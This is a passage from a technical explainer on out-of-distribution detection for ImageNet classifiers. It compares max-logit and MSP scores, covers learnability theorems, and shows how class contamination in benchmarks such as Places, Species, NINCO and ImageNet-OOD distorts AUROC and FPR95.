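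But using the correct names requires knowing the unknown classes in advance. The task then becomes ordinary classification with 522 extra options, and Rozumnyi and colleagues treat 13.8% as a lower bound on the error, not as the result of a usable detector. The best list that someone could make without this knowledge still missed more than half of the unfamiliar images. Lengthening the list reduced the error only up to 20 to 40 lookalikes per class, and beyond that the error rose slightly.

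The test also isn't direct evidence about ordinary classifiers. A vision-language model learns from captions about many kinds of things, possibly including tayras, whereas an ordinary classifier may have learned only what it needs for its own classes. The table for the eight classifiers provides some indirect evidence. On EVA02-L, a version of the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 12 points higher than the max logit's, so that network's features also contain useful information that isn't in the largest logit. On DINOv2-g, though, the best of the 21 scores was only 0.2 points better than the max logit.

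### Missing features and irrelevant ones

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tries to separate errors caused by features that the network lacks from errors caused by a score that uses the features badly. For four ImageNet networks, the paper trains a linear classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images by their features. An ordinary detector can't do this, because it has no unfamiliar images to learn from. The paper treats the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features.

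The classes in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K and don't overlap with the thousand known ones, but even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. The error, measured as 100% minus the AUROC, fell only slowly with larger networks trained on more data. It was still more than 5% with features from the largest network tested, a DINOv2 network trained on images from across the internet.

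This error estimates how much a linear detector would miss even if it were trained on examples of the unfamiliar classes. Calling the error "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might do better with the same features. But no score computed from the features, including the max logit, can recover a difference that is entirely absent from them.

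The second cause, irrelevant features, had a large effect. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in which the features vary, including many that don't help to detect a given set of unfamiliar images. Using only a smaller set of useful directions, chosen with the help of the unfamiliar images, raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and the plants in iNaturalist.

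The paper makes a different objection to logit-based scores, which is that they measure how confident the classifier is about the label, while detection depends on whether any label applies. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, which makes their label uncertain even though they are familiar. In a comparison of only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of only around 60%. Conversely, the networks were often very confident about striped textures, and the scores did little better than chance on them. Using the max logit reduces the problem with uncertain labels, as the ambiguous dog showed, but not the problem with confident predictions on unfamiliar images.

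The paper concludes that detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained on familiar ones is fundamentally flawed. The experiments do show that ordinary training doesn't guarantee success. But a score that measures something slightly different from unfamiliarity can still be useful if the two usually go together, and the max logit beats chance in most of the tests described so far. How often they go together also depends on the network. In the paper's results, the max logit's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 network.

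### What more training can fix

Training on more classes can give a network the features it lacks to distinguish an unfamiliar class from a similar trained one. This is probably why 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes improved detection so much in Dietterich and Guyer's test of the familiarity hypothesis. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven pairs of networks that differed in whether they were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset. This pretraining lowered the best FPR95 in every pair, by 4.7 points on average.

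They also looked at CLIP networks that were trained on about 12,000 ImageNet classes before the final training on the usual thousand. This extra step lowered the FPR95 by 3.4 points but changed the accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The extra labels apparently taught the networks distinctions they didn't need for the thousand known classes, as the okapi example would require.

A class treated as unfamiliar in such tests may have appeared in the network's earlier training. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a sudden jump in AUROC for networks that had trained on that collection. Some older tests used CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data for networks trained on ImageNet-21K, although Hendrycks and colleagues note that over 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10. Training on lookalikes is sensible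 for a company that needs to recognise a known list of them, but the results are then little evidence of how the network would handle something new.

Another option is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". In one experiment from the 2025 critique, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class helps with unfamiliar things that resemble its examples, so choosing those examples requires knowing roughly which unfamiliar things to expect.

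### Overlap that no score can remove

Some photographs don't show what distinguishes two classes. The animal may be too far away, or the only visible part may look the same in both species. The 980 images that Fi-ImageNet-1k's annotators couldn't resolve include such photographs, along with images that were corrupted or contained no object. If identical images can come from both a known and an unknown class, no function of the image can distinguish those cases.

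The effect on the AUROC can be surprisingly small. Let r be the share of familiar images that are ambiguous in this way and s the share of unfamiliar ones, and suppose the two groups look exactly alike within the ambiguous part. The best possible score puts all clear familiar images first, then the ambiguous images, then the clear unfamiliar ones. It goes wrong only when both images in a pair are ambiguous, which happens in a fraction rs of the pairs, and it wins half of those by chance:

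highest possible AUROC = 1 − rs/2

If an unknown class looks exactly like one of ten equally common known classes, then r is 0.1 and s is 1, so the highest possible AUROC is 0.95. Nobody could tell the unknown class from the known class it resembles, yet an AUROC of 0.95 could easily be read as a good result.

Reaching this limit, however, requires knowing which known class the unknown one resembles. Suppose the toy classifier's three classes, A, B and C, are equally common and look nothing like one another. If the unknown class looks exactly like one of them, the best ranking puts that class below the other two and has an AUROC of 0.83. The training data are the same whichever class it resembles, so a detector that learns only from them has to use the same ranking in all three cases. The AUROCs of any such ranking average 0.5 across the three cases, so in at least one case it falls 0.33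 or more short of the best possible result, and more pictures of A, B and C wouldn't help.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a much more general result of this kind. They call detection learnable if, as the amount of familiar data grows, a single learning method using only that data approaches the best AUROC its family of scores allows. The method must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, at a rate that doesn't depend on the combination. A learnable problem can therefore have a best AUROC well below 1.

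Their first impossibility theorem for the AUROC covers any combination, including ones that overlap. Detection is then not learnable if the family contains two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, as nearly every useful family does. The proof uses the condition that the best AUROC for a mixture of unfamiliar classes must equal the average of the best AUROCs for each class separately. The three lookalikes violate this condition. An equal mixture of the three is identical to the familiar data, so its best AUROC is 0.5, whereas the average of their separate bests is 0.83.

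Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. Their second theorem applies to families that can rank any single input below all the others and that have limited flexibility, as measured by the VC dimension. If this dimension is d and the number of possible inputs is at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), detection is not learnable. The unfamiliar class could be almost anywhere outside the familiar data, and a family of limited flexibility can't cover every possibility. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar negative result even for a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case.

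Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the family contains a perfect ranking for every combination. Digital images are finite in number, but there are too many for any real network to provide such a family. A more practical result covers the case of only a few familiar datasets, which is usual when building a classifier. Here they measure the combined error of the accept-or-reject decision and the classification, and detection is learnable exactly when a single classifier can be close to the best for all the unfamiliar data in question. They consider this plausible when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

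These theorems concern the worst case over a range of possible unknown classes, so they don't predict how well the max logit will do on any particular one. There may be no other animal that looks exactly like a zebra, and the unknown classes a wildlife camera encounters are far from arbitrary. But the theorems rule out a detector that works equally well for every possible unknown class, so Fang and colleagues recommend different algorithms for different situations.

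## Test sets that contain the trained classes

Some of the overlap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images comes from mistakes in the test sets. In one common ImageNet test, a photograph labelled "hayfield" counts as out-of-distribution, although "hay" is one of the thousand trained classes. A large logit for "hay" therefore counts as an error, even when the network has correctly recognised the hay.

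Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests assume that no OOD image shows an object from a trained class, even in the background. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected about 400 random images from each of the most widely used test sets. In three of the sets, more than half of the images they could judge showed such an object.

### Names, backgrounds and lookalikes

The class names themselves often overlap. The hayfield comes from Places, whose 50 categories were supposed to be absent from ImageNet but also include cornfields (ImageNet has "corn") and lagoons (it has "lakeshore" and "seashore"). ImageNet takes its hierarchy of concepts from a database called WordNet. Removing every class above or below a trained one in that hierarchy would catch "pastry dough", a kind of "dough", and "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. But the hierarchy has gaps, so this would miss "herbivore",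 which isn't connected to the cattle class, and "police dog", which mostly shows German shepherds but isn't above or below any other dog class.

Some test images also contain objects from the trained classes that their labels don't indicate. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" category of a texture collection contains zebras. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this incidental contamination, and they call overlapping class names categorical contamination.

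Third, two classes can have different meanings but the same pictures. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of "basin", which one benchmark treats as unfamiliar even though many basin images are indistinguishable from those of the trained class "lakeside". Similarly, nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a trained class.

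One test image shows a flying fox, which is not a trained class, with oranges in the background. Like the photograph of a dog beside an unfamiliar machine, it contains both familiar and unfamiliar objects, so whether the detector should accept it depends on what the detector is for.

### How much the figures change

Let c be the share of OOD test images that are contaminated, meaning that they show a trained class. Let A be the AUROC and F the FPR95 on the other, clean images, with ID as the positive class. The simplest assumption is that contaminated images have the same score distribution as ordinary ID images.

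For the AUROC, one draws a random ID image and a random image from the OOD set. With probability 1 − c the second image is clean, and the ID image wins with probability A. With probability c it is contaminated, so both images come from the same distribution of scores and each is equally likely to win. For the FPR95, the threshold accepts a share F of the clean images and 95% of the contaminated ones. Therefore

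measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + c/2

measured FPR95 = (1 − c)F + 0.95c

If 20% of the OOD set belongs to the trained classes and scores like in-distribution data, a clean AUROC of 0.97 becomes 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.876, and a clean FPR95 of 10% becomes 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%. Even a detector that separates the clean images perfectly would get an AUROC of only 0.90 and an FPR95 of 19%.

The AUROC falls by c(A − 0.5) and the FPR95 rises by c(0.95 − F), so both metrics worsen more for better detectors. Under this assumption, two detectors keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks to 1 − c times its original size.

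The effect is much worse if OOD is the positive class, because the threshold then has to flag 95% of the OOD set. With c = 0.2, flagging every clean image covers only 80% of the set. The other 15 points must come from the contaminated 20%, so the threshold has to flag at least three quarters of the contaminated images. It also flags at least three quarters of the ordinary ID images, so the FPR95 is at least 75%.

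#### When contaminated images don't score like familiar ones

A plate at the edge of a photograph may raise its logit less than a plate in the centre. A more general version of the formulas allows for this:

measured AUROC = (1 − c)A + cB

measured FPR95 = (1 − c)F + cG

B is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random contaminated one, and G is the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts. The simple version sets B to 0.5 and G to 0.95. If the detector misses many of the trained objects, B is higher and G is lower, so the detector's mistakes make the test look less distorted.

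This can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose c is 0.3. The stronger detector has a clean AUROC of 0.95 and recognises the trained objects so well that its B is 0.5. The weaker one has a clean AUROC of 0.90 and a B of 0.75. The measured AUROC is then 0.815 for the stronger detector and 0.855 for the weaker one.

The photograph of the flying fox is a real example of this. A vision transformer identified the oranges in it with high confidence, which counted as a false acceptance. A ResNet-50 classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so this counted as a success.

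### The audit and what cleaning changed

The contamination rates in the next table come from an audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who left unclear images out of the calculation. The FPR95s come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested the EVA02-L network on eleven full sets and on the cleaned samples from that audit. Each is the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detection scores achieved. The last column shows the full-set FPR95 predicted by the simple formula from the contamination rate and the cleaned FPR95.

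| OOD set | Contaminated (%) | Cleaned images | FPR95, full (%) | FPR95, cleaned (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 383 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 368 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9 | 236 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 31 |
| COOD | 38.2 | 212 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 42 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 309 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 29 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 288 | 21.2 | 9.7 | 32 |
| Places | 59.5 | 153 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 60 |
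| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4 | 151 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 54 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6 | 208 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 54 |
| Species | 57.0 | 172 | 40.2 | 15.1 | 61 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 235 | 48.2 | 35.7 | 55 |
| Mean | 32.9 | | 22.6 | 12.2 | 39 |

The mean FPR95 falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, which removes nearly half of the apparent error. But the simple formula overestimates the FPR95 of the full sets in every row, predicting a mean of 39% instead of 22.6%. The detectors must have rejected many of the contaminated images, perhaps because the trained objects were small or looked unusual.

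This is probably due in part to how Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the detection scores, since they picked the best of the 21 separately for each full set and each cleaned sample. That favours a score that wrongly rejects trained classes when the set is contaminated, and one that happened to do well on those particular images when the sample is cleaned and small.

The cleaned samples are also small. The 7.3% on the easy split comes from only 151 images and has a standard error of about 2 points, while the 24.0% on the hard split has a standard error of about 3 points. Cleaning also removed unclear images, some of which may have been difficult for the network as well as for people. As a partial check on the selection problem, Rozumnyi and colleagues merged the eleven cleaned samples into one set of 2,715 images. On this set, a single score, Mahalanobis++, had an FPR95 of 12.2%, although this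 figure gives more weight to the easier sets, which kept more of their images.

Cleaning also widens the FPR95 gap between the easy and hard splits that Vaze and colleagues built, from 3 points on the full sets to nearly 17 on the cleaned samples. The easy split is more contaminated, which had hidden much of the difference in difficulty. Similarity therefore probably has a larger effect than the original comparison suggested.

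#### The effect on the max logit

Bitterwolf and colleagues also report before-and-after results for individual scores, which avoids the selection problem. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for one vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Score | Places, all | Places, cleaned | Species, all | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
| Max logit | 50.1 | 28.1 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
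| Mahalanobis distance | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

Cleaning the test sets lowers the max logit's FPR95 by 22 points on Places and 30 on Species. On Species, its FPR95 was only slightly lower than the MSP's before cleaning (65.5% against 66.2%), but it is 5 points lower on the cleaned images.

For the max logit, the simple formula gives 69% on the uncleaned Species sample, fairly close to the measured 65.5%. On Places it gives 68%, far above the measured 50.1%. The measured values imply that the max logit accepted about 88% of the images the audit removed from Species, but slightly less than two thirds of those removed from Places. One likely reason is that a photographer documenting a species puts it in the centre, while an object from a trained class may be only a small part of a picture of a place.

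The same problem may affect the Species results for networks trained on ImageNet-21K, described in the previous section. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen species outside ImageNet-21K, yet most of the images in the audit showed a class from the smaller ImageNet. The largest group, fungi, mostly coincides with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Contamination may therefore partly explain the low average AUROC, but it doesn't easily explain the differences between groups, since fungi had one of the higher AUROCs.

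### The max logit on clean test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They looked at every image themselves, alongside the five trained classes that a vision transformer ranked highest for it, and removed the image if an object from a trained class was even partly visible or if they couldn't decide. They read the class names broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the trained class is called "orangutan", even though the scientific name listed with it refers only to the Bornean species.

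The table gives AUROC / FPR95 in percent, averaged over the 64 classes. "Pretrained" means that the network first learned from ImageNet-21K.

| Network | MSP | Max logit |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained | 87.2 / 51.9 | 92.5 / 37.8 |
| ViT-B, not pretrained | 81.4 / 69.5 | 84.2 / 67.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 87.9 / 47.2 | 87.6 / 41.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, not pretrained | 81.1 / 64.7 | 76.2 / 71.5 |
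| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 81.5 / 72.4 | 81.5 / 74.3 |

Neither score is better in general once the trained classes are removed from the test sets. The max logit had a better FPR95 than the MSP on all nine networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, but on just three of the twelve without extra training data. It had a better AUROC on five of the nine and one of the twelve. For a pretrained ViT-B, the max logit's advantage came mainly from the easier classes, and it did about as well as the MSP on the hardest ones.

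#### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

Most of NINCO's images come from outside the ImageNet collection, so a detector might respond to a difference in photographic style. Yang and colleagues wanted to remove this clue as well. They took their images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the trained classes, and narrowed them down in several steps:

1. They removed the thousand trained classes and everything above or below them in the WordNet hierarchy.
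2. They removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday categories such as "herbivore".
3. They removed classes that could count as new versions of something known. For a classifier that separates dogs from vehicles, for instance, a cat could be either a new class or another kind of animal.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the trained ones, and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images.

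The resulting test set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes. (ImageNet-1K-OOD in the earlier table is a different set.) The next table compares ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, which has little contamination but comes from a different source. The AUROCs are in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
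| Max logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Largest cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 |

The max logit's lead over the MSP shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.7, and no score beats the MSP by more than 0.9. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer scores mostly respond to changes in how an image looks. They also compared sketches of trained classes with ImageNet-OOD photographs of untrained classes, and the results support this conclusion. The max logit ranked the sketch as more familiar in only 41.0% of pairs and the MSP in 46.4%, so both did worse than chance.

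However, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes, so image style may not explain the whole difference between the two columns. All 13 networks were convolutional and were trained without extra data, and the max logit also did poorly on NINCO with most networks of that kind.

Yang and colleagues traced the 0.7 points to familiar images that the network had misclassified. The max logit gave these images higher ranks than the MSP did, but ranked the unfamiliar images almost exactly the same. This is another case of the trade-off between finding new classes and catching the classifier's mistakes.

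Careful cleaning can also make a test easier. ImageNet-OOD leaves out all animals and plants, and lookalikes such as the viola, which people can hardly tell from a violin. A wildlife camera or a plant-identification app would meet the cases that ImageNet-OOD excludes. For EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO, but 65.0% on the lookalikes of Fi-ImageNet-1k.

### Unfamiliar images in the familiar set

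The familiar data also contains errors. In nearly all of these tests it is ImageNet's validation set, and the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k make up about 1.3% of that set. A detector is right to reject the tayra labelled "weasel", but the test counts the rejection as a false alarm.

The effect on the AUROC is small. If a share d of the ID set scores like the OOD set, the AUROC becomes (1 − d)A + d/2, by the same argument as before. With d = 0.013, a clean AUROC of A = 0.970 would fall to 0.964. The actual loss is probably smaller, because these images resemble trained classes and so tend to score higher than ordinary OOD images.

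The errors matter more near the threshold, where there are few ID images. The usual threshold rejects 5% of the ID set, or 2,500 of the 50,000 images. With the max logit on EVA02-L, roughly 210 of those, about one in twelve, would belong to no trained class. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid this in their own tests by removing the 655 images and the 980 that stayed ambiguous.

These errors are hard to find. Of the 474 validation images that ReImageNet had marked as belonging to no class, Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that only 205 did not. They found a trained class in 197 and couldn't decide on the other 72. Nobody can easily keep a thousand class names in mind, so audits of OOD sets have probably also missed some objects from the trained classes. Showing annotators a network's top five classes helps, but it helps least when the network has failed to recognize the object.

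### Classes seen in pretraining

Contamination usually makes a detector look worse than it is, but the detector can look better than it is if the network saw the unfamiliar classes in pretraining.

Hendrycks and colleagues raised the problem in response to claims that large vision transformers had made OOD detection almost trivial. Those claims were based on networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and tested with the other as the out-of-distribution dataset. Over 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10 classes, so such a network had already learned to recognise many of the supposedly unknown objects. The Species results, though affected by contamination, do not support these claims, because the vision transformer did slightly worse than the ResNet.

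Bitterwolf and colleagues sorted NINCO's 64 classes by whether ImageNet-21K contains an overlapping class, then checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with the overlapping ones. They found no substantial difference, which suggests that pretraining also improves the features for classes it didn't include. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differed in difficulty for several networks that weren't trained on ImageNet-21K.

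ImageNet-OOD is more vulnerable to this problem than NINCO, because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have been trained on the test images themselves, with their correct labels. This may explain the jump in AUROC for such networks mentioned in the previous section. Taking the unfamiliar images from the same source as the familiar ones removes differences in style, but also makes it more likely that a pretrained network was trained on them.
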